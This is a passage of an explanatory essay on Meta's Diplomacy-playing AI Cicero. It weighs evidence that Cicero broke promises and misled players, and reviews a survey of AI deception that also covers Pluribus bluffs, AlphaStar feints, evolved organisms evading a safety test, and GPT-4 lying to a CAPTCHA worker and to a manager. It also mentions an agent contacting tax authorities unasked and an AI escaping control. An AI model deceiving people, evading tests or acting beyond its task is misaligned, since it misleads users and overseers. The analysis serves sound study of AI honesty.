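The annex also explains why the team didn't tell Cicero's opponents that a bot was in their game. The team wanted to measure Cicero's skill fairly and see how well it could pass as human. The webDiplomacy site does tell users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players. Afterwards, the team told all the participants about the bot, asked permission to publish their conversations with it, and gave them ways to get in touch.

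The 2022 blog post *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* called the work by FAIR, Meta's AI research group, fabulous. It noted that the site's terms had warned players and suggested that someone could repeat the study with an explicit alert.

A general notice on a website is a weak form of consent, because someone in an online league for people can reasonably assume the other six players are human. Asking permission afterwards let the players decide about publication but not about taking part. Each player probably lost little, perhaps a few hours and some annoyance. Still, it's awkward that the team listed bot disclosure as a safeguard in one part of the annex and defended non-disclosure in the next, even though the rules they cited were for commercial and political uses.

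The team had used a middle option in its no-press tournament, where players knew that each game included a bot but not which player it was. This would have been harder with Cicero, because players could have questioned each other until they found the bot. Telling players that a bot was present would have made their consent more meaningful but the measurement of Cicero's skill less reliable.

Meta published Cicero's code and trained models along with the paper and said it hoped researchers would build on them "in a responsible manner". It was more careful with the players' messages, and outside researchers had to submit a proposal to get access to that data. webDiplomacy had removed personal information before handing the messages over. When the team compared its automatic method with 100 games redacted by hand, the method had missed nothing.

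By contrast, Brown and Sandholm had kept the code for Pluribus private. The two decisions are consistent if the main concern is whether someone could use the program to cheat people directly. Someone with a copy of Pluribus could immediately use it to take money from poker players, while someone with a copy of Cicero could at worst spoil some Diplomacy games. But this reasoning doesn't address the Effective Altruism Forum commenter's worry about what people might build with the published method. The release also benefited safety research, since people outside Meta could run Cicero against new opponents and check what it was good at.

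### Would researchers restrain themselves?

Branwen cited Cicero as a counterexample for anyone who believed that AI researchers would recognise danger and regulate themselves. He expected that they would not, and joked that someone was already planning to build the "Torment Nexus". In the popular joke he was referring to, a technology company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, a terrible machine from a novel that warned people not to build it. In a version that circulated about Cicero, a company builds the program from a blog post titled "Don't Create AI that Tries to Break out of Boxes".

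Holtman agreed that researchers would not regulate themselves, and cited the annex as evidence. He thought the Cicero team had openly acknowledged that the technology could be used for good or bad and had gone ahead anyway, so the rest of the world would have to regulate its later uses.

Other readers compared Cicero with a drug-discovery project whose researchers had never considered misuse. Earlier in 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that their software had suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. They had run the software this way as an exercise for a conference, and wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". One LessWrong commenter wanted people in machine learning to learn about misuse as part of their training, as chemists do. Such training would have helped the drug researchers, but it probably wouldn't have stopped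 Cicero, because Meta's team had already thought about manipulation and considered the risk acceptable.

Adam Lerer, a member of the Cicero team, wrote that they had abandoned deception because Cicero was bad at estimating how much a lie would hurt it later. The reason he gave was about performance rather than ethics. In *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Erich Grunewald wondered whether the team had first tried to make Cicero deceptive and changed course only because it didn't help, which Lerer's remark doesn't settle.

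One commenter on Mowshowitz's post defended Meta by arguing that the accusation of recklessness depends on when people expect AGI. If AGI is only about five years away, almost any current project might affect how it turns out, and teaching a program to deceive could matter. If AGI is much further off, Cicero was a fun technical challenge that would probably make no difference, because an AI would need much stronger social reasoning than Cicero had to deceive people in the real world. The commenter believed that Meta's staff generally didn't expect AGI soon, and so had not knowingly done something that everyone agreed was wrong.

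This is a good answer to the charge that Meta acted in bad faith, but a weaker one to the charge that the project was dangerous, since Meta's researchers could have been sincere and still wrong about how close AGI was. Cicero's design, which limited it to one game, is better evidence that it was harmless.

If Cicero was harmless, the decision to build it is also weak evidence of how researchers would behave when faced with real danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful laboratory would go ahead with 90% of harmless projects but only 20% of dangerous ones, while a careless laboratory would go ahead with 90% of both. An observer who thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be either kind learns nothing about which it is from seeing it go ahead with a harmless project. If the project is dangerous, the probability that the laboratory is careless rises from 50% to 82%. Cicero therefore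 supports Branwen's lesson about self-restraint only if it was more dangerous than it appears to have been.

Miles made his request weeks after Cicero's league games had ended on October 13, so Meta did not ignore it. He had also asked people not to build a superhuman player, and Cicero was not superhuman. Grunewald thought that if Cicero revealed a bad culture at Meta, the same was probably true of any AI project of that size. He believed Meta paid too little attention to existential risk, but he had believed that before Cicero.

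Another commenter had once imagined that the first AI to escape its makers' control would be a superintelligence that worked out how to do it on its own. After Cicero, they thought it more likely that people would train a narrow program specifically to escape. Such a program might spread across the internet and cause a lot of trouble but be able to do little else, so its escape might serve as a warning before anything more capable arrived.

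### Who found the news alarming

One commenter thought Cicero shouldn't much change the minds of people who already knew about AI safety, but had found that news of it was very effective at making other people think AI was scary. Another suggested that this was because most people see a program that writes text or draws pictures as a tool, whereas Cicero makes plans and talks others into helping it, so it seems more like an agent.

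Press reactions partly fit this. The gaming site Kotaku called Meta's trailer "distressing". PC Gamer's *Now Zuckerberg's building AIs to destroy us meatbags in grand strategy games* was half joking, and told readers the program wouldn't take over the world just yet because it could only play Diplomacy. But The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* welcomed the result as a "rare piece of good news from Meta" and stressed that Cicero was not superhuman.

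Familiarity with AI didn't always make people calmer, either. The commenter who found the news depressing already knew the algorithms existed, but was upset by the purpose Meta had chosen for them.

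## What the game records show about Cicero's honesty and persuasion

Much of the alarm about Cicero came from the belief that Meta had taught a program to lie. Meta's researchers said in their paper that they had taught it to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", which they found notable in a game where dishonesty is common. Outside researchers have since compared that description with messages from Cicero's games, and one group has run new games in which people labelled their own lies.

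### What Meta claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in their paper that Cicero bases its messages on the moves it intends to play that turn, and that this "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". A message should therefore match Cicero's plan when it is sent. They did not claim that Cicero would stick to the plan or tell anyone when it changed. Meta's promotional video, as quoted by Erich Grunewald, went much further and called Cicero "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative".

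Cicero's dialogue model learned from lies as well as truthful messages, so accounts that say it learned only from truthful ones are slightly wrong. The team removed probable lies only when training the model that labels messages with moves. Suppose a player wrote "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacked. The labelling model should pair that message with orders that don't attack Belgium. The dialogue model then learns to write "I won't attack Belgium" when it receives peaceful orders, and should be less likely to write it when it receives orders to attack. This depends on accurate labels, which were right 97% of the time on a small test set that the team labelled by hand.

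Members of the team added qualifications in public. Mike Lewis wrote on Twitter that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind" (Rock Paper Shotgun, *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*). In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, a team member posting as MetaAI_Official said that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed, but that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". In the same thread, Andrew Goff said that Cicero only lied by accident. He said the team could see that its messages matched its plan when it sent them, and that the plan changed later.

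Goff also wrote that Cicero tends to give backstabbing a low value, and that it gets clearly better results when it is honest and works with allies over the long term. Meta advertised Cicero's strength "through its use of honesty". Testing this would require comparing Cicero with an otherwise identical version that was free to lie. Adam Lerer, however, said the team abandoned deception because Cicero couldn't judge how much a lie would hurt it later. If so, lying may have failed because Cicero was bad at it, and a program with better judgment might benefit from some lies.

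The same weakness affects Cicero's promises. A player considering breaking one has to weigh the immediate gain against the loss of trust, but Cicero didn't model how its conversations affected trust on later turns.

### How honest messages can mislead

A player who plans an attack can say nothing to the victim. One LessWrong commenter thought Cicero had copied this behavior, because the model that decides when it sends messages had learned from people. That model did not receive Cicero's plans as input, so it could copy the behavior only from signs on the board and in the conversation. But Bakhtin and colleagues added a rule, based on the plans, that made Cicero try to message any player it intended to support or join in an attack on a common opponent. After the first two game years, this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns. There was no such rule for players Cicero intended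 to attack, so its plans prompted messages only to partners.

Cicero can also leave a planned attack out of its messages. Its intent contains orders for all its units, but a message may mention only one of them. The same commenter described a player who plans to attack France in Belgium and Russia in Norway, and who talks truthfully to France about Norway without mentioning Belgium.

The filters deliberately remove some honest messages. Bakhtin and colleagues compared Diplomacy to rock-paper-scissors, where players shouldn't announce that they are about to play rock. To avoid revealing plans in this way, one filter drops the worst three of eight candidate messages when the stakes are high. For example, if Cicero, as England, plans to seize the French port of Brest, four of its eight candidate messages to France might mention the attack. If the filter drops three of those four and Cicero picks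 at random from the remaining five messages, the chance that it reveals the attack falls from 50% to 20%. All eight messages may be honest, but Cicero's choice among them depends partly on what France would do after reading them.

Combined with the filter against messages that contradict the intent, this favours messages that neither deny an attack nor reveal it.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023) cites Cicero as a program that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. This doesn't describe Cicero's filter well, because Meta's engineers added the filter and it works by predicting the other player's moves.

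The intent also covers less than what people discuss in Diplomacy. It lists orders only for Cicero and the player it is writing to, and the planner chooses only the current turn's orders. A model that imitates people fills in the moves for later turns, because the team wanted to save time and thought the future too uncertain for careful planning to matter much. Cicero may therefore promise something for next year without any plan to keep the promise. A list of orders also can't express a condition ("if Germany attacks you, I'll help") or a reason.

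Grunewald found a recorded game in which Cicero gave a human player a doubtful reason for a move. Cicero, playing Turkey, said it would move a fleet into the Black Sea to support the player's move into Romania. It did intend to move the fleet, but its unit in Bulgaria was already supporting the player's move. Grunewald presumed that the fleet's real purpose was to strengthen Turkey against the player.

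Finally, some messages contradict the plan. Of 1,013 messages that an early version of Cicero wrote in five games, 20 didn't match its plan. The filter caught 13 of the 20 and also removed 24% of the other messages. That leaves seven contradictions in about 760 messages, or roughly one per game, since Cicero usually sent about 130 messages a game. When the experts rated messages in 126 situations, they found that 7% of the unfiltered ones didn't fit the plan. If the filter worked equally well there, about four contradictions would get through per game.

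The rate may be worse when Cicero plans an attack, which is when honesty matters most. People rarely admit to hostile plans in writing, so the dialogue model had few examples of honest messages paired with hostile orders. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged this problem.

### Can honest parts make a deceptive whole?

Gwern Branwen argued that a system made of honest parts can still be deceptive, because honesty, like security and reliability, is "a system-level property, not a part-level property". Cicero estimates how much each option will help it to win. Branwen suggested that if some statements tend to lead to betrayals that help Cicero, those betrayals may raise the statements' estimated value. Cicero could then prefer one honest message to another because it will later create an opening for betrayal, even though no part of the program has planned one. Branwen wasn't sure that Cicero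 worked this way, because its planner is complicated.

Grunewald corrected Branwen's description of Cicero as trained end to end, which would mean that the results of games shaped all its parts together. The dialogue model was trained separately to imitate people, and the self-play games contained no conversations, so winning and losing never taught Cicero which words help it win. Grunewald still found Branwen's point plausible, because Cicero could have picked up deceptive habits in how it chooses and discards its intents.

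In an invented example, Cicero is playing Germany, and a French army in Burgundy guards the border between them. Of France's plausible moves, the best for Cicero is sending that army south to Marseilles. Cicero suggests this and truthfully says that it won't enter Burgundy this turn. On the next turn, Burgundy is empty, and Cicero plans again and finds that attacking is now its best move. Each message matched Cicero's plan at the time. But Cicero had learned through self-play to value a position more highly when it is next to an undefended neighbour, so the chance to attack may have been part of why Cicero suggested the move to Marseilles.

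Branwen's general point therefore still holds after Grunewald's correction. Someone could test whether Cicero behaved this way in practice by checking whether its suggestions left its partners more exposed than human allies' suggestions did.

### The disputed transcripts

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts from Cicero's games for *AI Deception*, their survey of AI systems that mislead people. They rejected Meta's description and gave examples of what they called premeditated deception, betrayal and bald-faced lies. Cicero's defenders could reply that in such cases Cicero had changed its plan or the language model had made an error.

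The most serious charge concerns a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to protect England against any invasion there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before allying with England.

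That would be a strong argument about a person, who would normally still have the deal with Germany in mind when making the promise to England. But Cicero recomputes its plan after every message it sends or receives. The order of the messages doesn't rule out that Cicero planned to attack England while talking with Germany, dropped that plan while talking with England, and returned to it afterwards. Settling the question would require seeing the intent Cicero was using when it wrote to England, but Park and colleagues argue from the messages. Goff said that Cicero meant what it wrote, but he was speaking generally and had an interest in defending the project.

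Cicero's promise to England was also conditional. Orders can't express a condition, so Cicero could have made the promise with no plan behind it. Or Cicero may already have been planning to attack, and the message may have been one of the contradictions the filter missed.

Cicero's design makes full premeditation unlikely, because it evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn. Park and colleagues, however, describe it as building a fake alliance in advance to trick England into leaving itself undefended. The filter that predicts reactions could have favoured a reassuring message to England within a single turn, but that would be a much weaker form of premeditation. The innocent explanations remain possible for this transcript, although England was misled either way.

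In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. A change of plan easily explains this, but Park and colleagues' complaint still applies, because they argue that an honest partner has to keep its promises as well as mean them when it makes them. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "largely honest and helpful", since a person who changed plans and kept quiet about it would get little credit for having been sincere at first.

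In another betrayal, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked a human playing Russia after the two had agreed not to fight. When the human asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. Park and colleagues describe this as Cicero explaining its deception. But the dialogue model received only the planned orders, without the planner's reasons for them, so its answer is poor evidence of why Cicero attacked. It may just be what a human player would say. Cicero could again have attacked because its plan changed.

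A LessWrong commenter noticed something similar in a video of Cicero playing, possibly from the same game. Austria tells Russia it will keep Galicia, a region between them, free of troops, and 51 seconds later in the video it moves an army there.

In the last example, a technical fault had stopped Cicero for ten minutes, and a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A change of plan can't excuse this reply, but a language-model error explains it well. The team knew that the model tended to invent a personal life, but the list of blocked phrases didn't catch this message. Meta even presented "casual chit-chat" as one of Cicero's abilities.

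Park and colleagues suggest that the girlfriend message may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. That is possible, but it doesn't mean Cicero chose the message for that reason. The planner works with orders, and a remark about a phone call would hardly change its predictions of what players will do. Meta's team, though, did want Cicero to pass as human.

A handful of examples from thousands of messages can't show how often Cicero misled people, or whether human players did so more often. Park and colleagues also say that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game against England and Germany by a wide margin. To support that claim, they would need some idea of how Cicero would have done without deception.

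### Games in which players labelled their own lies

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* supplies some of the missing rates. The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the other seats. They recruited the humans from Diplomacy forums and paid each at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in Meta's league, and knew they would be playing with a bot. Together, people and bots sent 27,665 messages.

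Before each round of talks, the human players entered their planned moves, and the researchers recorded Cicero's intents. The players also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that how much an AI model deceives is "an important and difficult question".

To compare words with moves, the researchers used abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence. They had people annotate 8,878 utterances from earlier human games and trained a program to do the same for new messages. They then measured two things:

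- A broken commitment occurs when a player says they will make a move, or agrees to make it, and their final orders don't include it. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, had used this idea in earlier work on Diplomacy programs.
- Persuasion occurs when one player suggests a move that the other wasn't planning, and the other then makes it.

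Changing plans without saying so counts as breaking a commitment. The measure therefore covers the betrayals that Park and colleagues describe, whether or not Cicero meant its promises at first. It doesn't cover lies unrelated to commitments, such as the one about a girlfriend.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Suggestions that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human to human | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) | 21.1% |
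| Human to Cicero | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% (53 of 6,960) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% (77 of 13,319) | 7.0% |

Per message, Cicero broke its word to humans about half as often as humans did to each other. The program that flagged broken promises was not very reliable. In a test, 51% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. The comparison still holds if the program made the same errors with people and with Cicero, but the two write differently, so the errors may have differed too. The program also checked only one message back, so it missed promises that players made over a longer exchange. The rates are per message, not per promise, so a player who sends more messages looks more honest than one who breaks the same number of promises in fewer messages. Cicero sent about twice as many messages per seat as the humans did.

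Even so, the results don't support Park and colleagues' description of Cicero as an expert liar, at least compared with the people it played.

The human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. But they were very bad at spotting lies. Humans admitted to telling one another 45 lies, and the recipients caught five of them. Marking 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about three. The higher rate for Cicero probably reflects suspicion of bots more than anything Cicero did.

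People also lied more to Cicero than to one another. They admitted to 273 lies to it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* puts these at 3.7% of all the messages humans sent, and lies to other humans at 0.6%. Those figures exaggerate the difference, because humans sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent one another. Admitted lies made up about 5.3% of the messages humans sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those they sent to one another. The researchers think people lied to Cicero because they believed it didn't hold grudges.

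Cicero was also less persuasive than the humans. Both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but human players followed suggestions from other humans about twice as often as those from Cicero. The program that detected persuasion was more reliable, with 81% of its findings correct. Distrust may partly explain why players followed Cicero less often, since they knew that bots were present and often guessed which opponents were bots. Cicero may have been more persuasive in Meta's league, where nobody knew a bot was playing.

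The researchers scored how well players identified the bots, with 1 as a perfect score. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. Even people playing against Cicero for the first time reached an average of 0.77. The researchers concluded that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist. The scores are less impressive than they look, because about two thirds of each human's opponents were bots, so a player who called everyone a bot would usually have been right.

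Cicero won 20 of the 24 games despite its weaker persuasion. Because it held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. It would then have won 20 or more by luck about 1% of the time, so the result is good evidence that Cicero played better than these opponents. It averaged more supply centres than the humans with every country, though the difference was small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

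The researchers also tested whether Cicero needs to send messages at all. In 180 games with seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four couldn't. Some of the copies that could send messages used full language, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Messages about moves gave the largest gain, but it was only 0.2 supply centres per copy (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia.

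This is good evidence that Cicero gains little from talking to copies of itself, but weaker evidence about games with people, because a player who never answers messages would probably have trouble finding human allies. Still, this result and the persuasion rates suggest that Cicero won mostly through its moves, and they make Park and colleagues' claim that deception helped it win by a wide margin harder to accept without more evidence.

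### Using Cicero to detect deception

The same group later used part of Cicero to protect people from deception. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for offers that sound too good to be true. It uses Cicero's estimates of how well each player will do after a given set of moves to calculate three quantities, called bait, switch and edge.

Take the earlier example in which England offers to support a French attack on Belgium but could sail for Brest instead. France had been planning to cover Brest. With invented values for each player's expected share of the final score, the calculation goes like this:

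- Bait is what France gains by accepting the offer if England keeps its word. If France expects 0.20 from attacking with English support and 0.15 from covering Brest, the bait is 0.05.
- Switch is what France loses if it accepts and England breaks its word. If France would get only 0.10 after losing Brest, the switch is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10.
- Edge is what England gains from France's trust when it goes for Brest. If England gets 0.19 when France attacks Belgium and 0.14 when France covers Brest, the edge is 0.05.

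All three values are positive here, so France should be wary. But many honest offers produce similar values, because any ally who leaves a border open takes a risk. The detector therefore feeds the three values and a numerical summary of the message's wording into a small neural network, which estimates whether the message is a lie.

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained and tested the detector on 17,289 messages from 12 games between humans who had labelled their own lies. Of these messages, 842 were lies, including 286 about moves. In a test on 1,000 messages, including 80 lies, 95% of the messages the detector flagged were lies (a precision of 0.950). Flagging messages at random would give a precision of about 0.08. Two methods based on Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model from Meta, did no better than 0.147. When the researchers asked Llama directly whether each message was deceptive,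 it flagged almost half of them.

The advantage over language models may be smaller than it appears, because the version of Llama that Wongkamjan and colleagues used had only 8 billion parameters. Precision also doesn't measure how many lies a detector misses. A detector that flagged only 20 messages, 19 of them lies, would have a precision of 0.95 but miss 61 of the 80 lies. This matters because the researchers wanted above all to catch possible lies, so that people would question a suspicious offer before accepting it.

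The detector could also help with a program like Cicero, whose promises may be sincere at first. The part that reads messages was trained on human lies and might not transfer. But switch and edge measure how much a broken promise would hurt the recipient and help the sender, so they are the same whether the sender is already lying or changes its plan later.

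## The 2023–2024 survey that made the games examples of deception

Until 2023, people mostly discussed AlphaStar, Pluribus and Cicero as separate achievements. In August of that year, Peter Park and four co-authors cited all three in the preprint of *AI Deception* as examples of AI systems that had learned to deceive. The project began as Park's critique of Meta's claim that Cicero was honest and grew into a survey largely because co-author Dan Hendrycks suggested widening it. The survey includes several Cicero transcripts and a paragraph each on AlphaStar and Pluribus. Park and colleagues published a revised version in the journal *Patterns* on May 10, 2024.

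### A definition that leaves out intentions

Philosophers traditionally define lying as saying something the speaker believes is false because the speaker wants the listener to believe it. Researchers disagree about whether an AI program can believe or want anything. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to reach some outcome other than the truth. A program meets this definition if it causes false beliefs regularly rather than by accident, and if those beliefs help bring about something its training or design promotes, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

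One of their examples is a simulated robot hand that OpenAI researchers trained to grasp a ball by asking people which of two attempts they preferred. The people watched from a single camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and won their approval. The program didn't need to know that anyone was watching, because training kept whatever earned approval. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a later survey, also took its definition from outside human psychology, in this case from research on how animals deceive each other.

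In an appendix, Park and colleagues argue that today's systems may have beliefs and goals. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what it does in a system, not on what the system is made of. But they want their definition of deception to work whether or not the systems have beliefs and goals. Someone who thinks language models only play roles can still say that the models sometimes learn to play deceptive ones.

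Much of what they write about Cicero goes beyond this definition. They accuse Cicero of premeditation, which is a claim about its plans and intentions, and a player's false belief isn't enough to prove that. Under their definition, they only needed to show that Cicero regularly left other players with false beliefs that helped it win.

Park and colleagues were a little more cautious in the published version, adding that "systematic" is subjective and that they would use the definition "more as a guide than a consistently applicable standard".

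### Bluff, feint and broken promise

The evidence on Pluribus is a video from Carnegie Mellon University. In it, Pluribus didn't have the best cards but made a large bet of the kind that usually indicates a strong hand, and the other players folded.

It is unclear whether this bet induced a false belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pot holds $100 in the last round of betting and Pluribus bets another $100. An opponent who calls wins $200 if Pluribus is bluffing and loses $100 if it isn't. If one in three such bets is a bluff, calling gains nothing on average (⅓ × 200 − ⅔ × 100 = 0), so calling is no better than folding. A well-balanced strategy bluffs about that often. An opponent who knows this can't tell whether a particular bet is a bluff, but correctly believes the chance is one in three. Pluribus's bluffs therefore fit the definition only if its opponents underestimated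 how often it bluffed, which one hand on video can't show.

A feint fits better because the opponent forms a false belief and acts on it. According to Park and colleagues, AlphaStar would send forces to an area as a distraction, even when it had "no intention of launching an attack there". The published version replaces this with a sequence that an observer could check, in which AlphaStar sends the forces, the opponent's troops relocate, and AlphaStar attacks somewhere else.

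The survey's only source for the feints is a Vox article from January 24, 2019, the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar's first matches. An agent that set out to attack one place and switched targets when defenders arrived would look much the same as one that was feinting. AlphaStar also started by imitating human players, who feint too, so it may have copied the behaviour before it was trained to win.

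Park and colleagues write that skill at feinting helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active human players. In fact, the figure means that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of them, and it applies to the October version, which DeepMind trained differently from the one in the Vox article. Nobody measured how many games either version won by feinting. The survey makes a smaller mistake about Pluribus, saying it was the first to achieve superhuman play in "heads-up" (one-against-one) poker, when it did so in the six-player game.

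Unlike Pluribus's bluffs and AlphaStar's feints, Cicero's broken promises were verbal commitments that other players had reason to trust. A poker player has no reason to believe an opponent's bet is honest, and a StarCraft player has no reason to believe a troop movement is. In Diplomacy, two players can both gain by believing each other, so a player who ignores every promise will do badly.

Cicero can meet the definition of deception even if every promise it makes matches its plan at the time. If England seems to trust a promise, Cicero's planner predicts that England will leave something undefended, which makes an attack more attractive. England's belief is true at first, becomes false when the plan changes, and then helps Cicero. In the game Park and colleagues use as their main example, Cicero told Germany that "England thinks I'm supporting him".

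Park and colleagues changed their account of that game between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, they say Cicero promised to defend England in the North Sea. In the published paper, they say it promised to support England's move from the North Sea to Belgium, then attacked England in Belgium at the end of the turn. The published account is better evidence of a broken promise because it compares Cicero's words with its orders, but it doesn't show when Cicero's plan changed.

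| | Pluribus's bluff | AlphaStar's feint | Cicero's broken promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the opponent sees | A large bet | Troops moving | A written promise |
| Does the opponent have reason to trust it? | No | No | Yes, if both can gain |
| Does it cause a false belief? | Only if the opponent misjudges how often Pluribus bluffs | Yes | Yes, at the latest when the plan changes |
| Likely origin | Self-play | Human games, league training or both | Imitated messages and a planner that changes its mind |
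| Did the designers try to prevent it? | No | No | Partly |
| Evidence in the survey | One hand on video | One news article | Several transcripts |

These differences matter when someone uses the three games as evidence of a single trend. Bluffs and feints show that a program can learn to exploit what its opponent can't see. Only Cicero exploited an opponent's willingness to cooperate, which is closer to fraud and to the other harms that the survey discusses. Park, Goldstein and colleagues' summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, kept Cicero and AlphaStar as examples but left out Pluribus.

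### From games to a loss of control

Park and colleagues don't claim that a program that plays Diplomacy is dangerous in itself. Their argument, which they spread over several sections, goes roughly like this:

1. If a program can score better by causing false beliefs, training that rewards a high score can teach it to do so.
2. Developers who try to prevent this may fail.
3. General-purpose language models already deceive people in similar ways.
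4. Developers rely on tests to find out whether a system has learned something harmful, and a deceptive system could behave well during the tests.
5. AI systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them, and power over people would help with many goals.
6. People may therefore release a dangerous system, believing it to be safe, and lose control of it.

Pluribus is the best evidence of the three for the first premise because it learned to bluff without any human games to learn from. Cicero gets the most attention but is the weakest evidence, because winning and losing never shaped its messages. A program that Meta built in 2017 is more relevant. It learned to bargain with people over a set of items, and it feigned interest in items it had no use for so that it could concede them later. Its makers wrote that it had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

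Of the three systems, only Cicero is relevant to the second premise, since nobody tried to stop Pluribus from bluffing or AlphaStar from feinting. Park and colleagues conclude from Cicero that AI systems "can still unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when people try to make them honest. But Meta's safeguards only covered Cicero's plan at the time of each message, so most of the betrayals could have happened even if every safeguard had worked perfectly. The developers therefore asked for too little honesty and described the result too generously, which is also a way for safety work to fail.

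The best support for the second and fourth premises comes from outside the games. The researcher Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves and mutate. To remove mutations that sped up copying, he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied faster. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. When Ofria made the test environment more random, they evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast each organism copied compared with its ancestors. Park and colleagues call this deceiving a safety test. It shows that selection can defeat a test without the organisms intending to, but also that a determined researcher could fix the problem.

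The third premise is based on experiments with language models. In one, GPT-4 had to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA. When the person asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. People gave it hints at other points, but nobody suggested the lie. In another experiment, GPT-4 could protect an expensive object by pointing a burglar to the wrong room, and it did so 98.33% of the time. In a third, which appears only in the published version, GPT-4 traded on inside information under pressure and then lied to its manager about it.

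These results don't depend on the games, which add little to them. Language models learn from human writing, which contains a lot of deception, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be imitating that deception. If so, Pluribus and GPT-4 came to mislead people through different processes, and it would be a mistake to count them as repeated observations of the same one.

None of the three games supports the last two premises. Pluribus, AlphaStar and Cicero misled opponents, but nothing suggests that they misled their developers or behaved differently when tested. As an example of unintended goals, Park and colleagues cite Dan Neidle, a tax lawyer who asked an agent based on GPT-4 to research people selling an improper kind of tax avoidance scheme. The agent did the research and then, without being asked, tried to alert the UK's tax authority. This is very different from seeking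 power over people. The argument's conclusion may still be right, but its support comes from language models, Ofria's organisms and general reasoning about goals.

### Objections and replies

Many people would say that bluffing is part of poker and lying is part of Diplomacy. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a LessWrong post, describes lying in a game that encourages it as "at worst banal, and at best actively rational". Park and colleagues partly agree, writing that it's "not so surprising" when training that selects for deception produces it. They are concerned with what the training teaches rather than whether the opponents were treated fairly. This is a reasonable reply, but if everyone expected a poker program to bluff, seeing one bluff shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the danger.

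Consent leads to a similar result, because people who play poker or Diplomacy accept that others may mislead them about their cards or plans. Pluribus therefore did its opponents no wrong by bluffing. The players in Cicero's league had also accepted lies about moves, but they hadn't knowingly agreed to play against a machine. Nor had they accepted lies about who they were talking to, such as Cicero's claim to be on the phone with its girlfriend.

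Another objection is that a narrow system can't use its skill anywhere else. Park and colleagues reply that the research behind AlphaStar and Cicero could help other people build deceptive products. They imagine successors to Cicero that advise politicians and business leaders and make politics and business more dishonest than the buyers intended. This argument about what people can do with the published methods is stronger than one about what the programs themselves can do. But they don't name any product that came out of this research, and their examples of AI fraud involve voice cloning, deepfakes and language models, which have no obvious connection to the games.

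The definition has drawn criticism. In *Would AI Lie to You?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist James Hendler says that a lie requires an intention to make someone believe something untrue. In his view, AI systems have no intentions, so a program that generates text can't lie. Park and colleagues would answer that a false belief does the same damage whatever caused it. That answer seems right for someone deciding how to regulate a product. Intention matters more for predicting what the program will do next. If engineers block one way of misleading people, a program that is trying to mislead them will probably find another, unlike a program that merely copies a phrase.

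*We need to talk about Cicero* relays a LessWrong comment that goes further than Hendler. According to the comment, when Cicero wrote that it would keep the region of Galicia free of troops, it may have been only producing a phrase that winning players tend to use in that position, rather than making a promise. This is probably too dismissive. Cicero's messages usually matched its planned orders, so the phrase carried information about its plan at that moment.

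The second criticism is that Park and colleagues set too high a standard for honesty by requiring people to keep every commitment as well as mean it. *We need to talk about Cicero* gives the example of two people who plan to share a flat. In one version, the first person has already signed for another place but lets the second go on believing they'll live together. In the other, the first person fully intends to share the flat, then gets a dream job in another town and pulls out. Park and colleagues' standard would make the first person dishonest in both versions, which seems wrong if the person with the new job tells the other right away.

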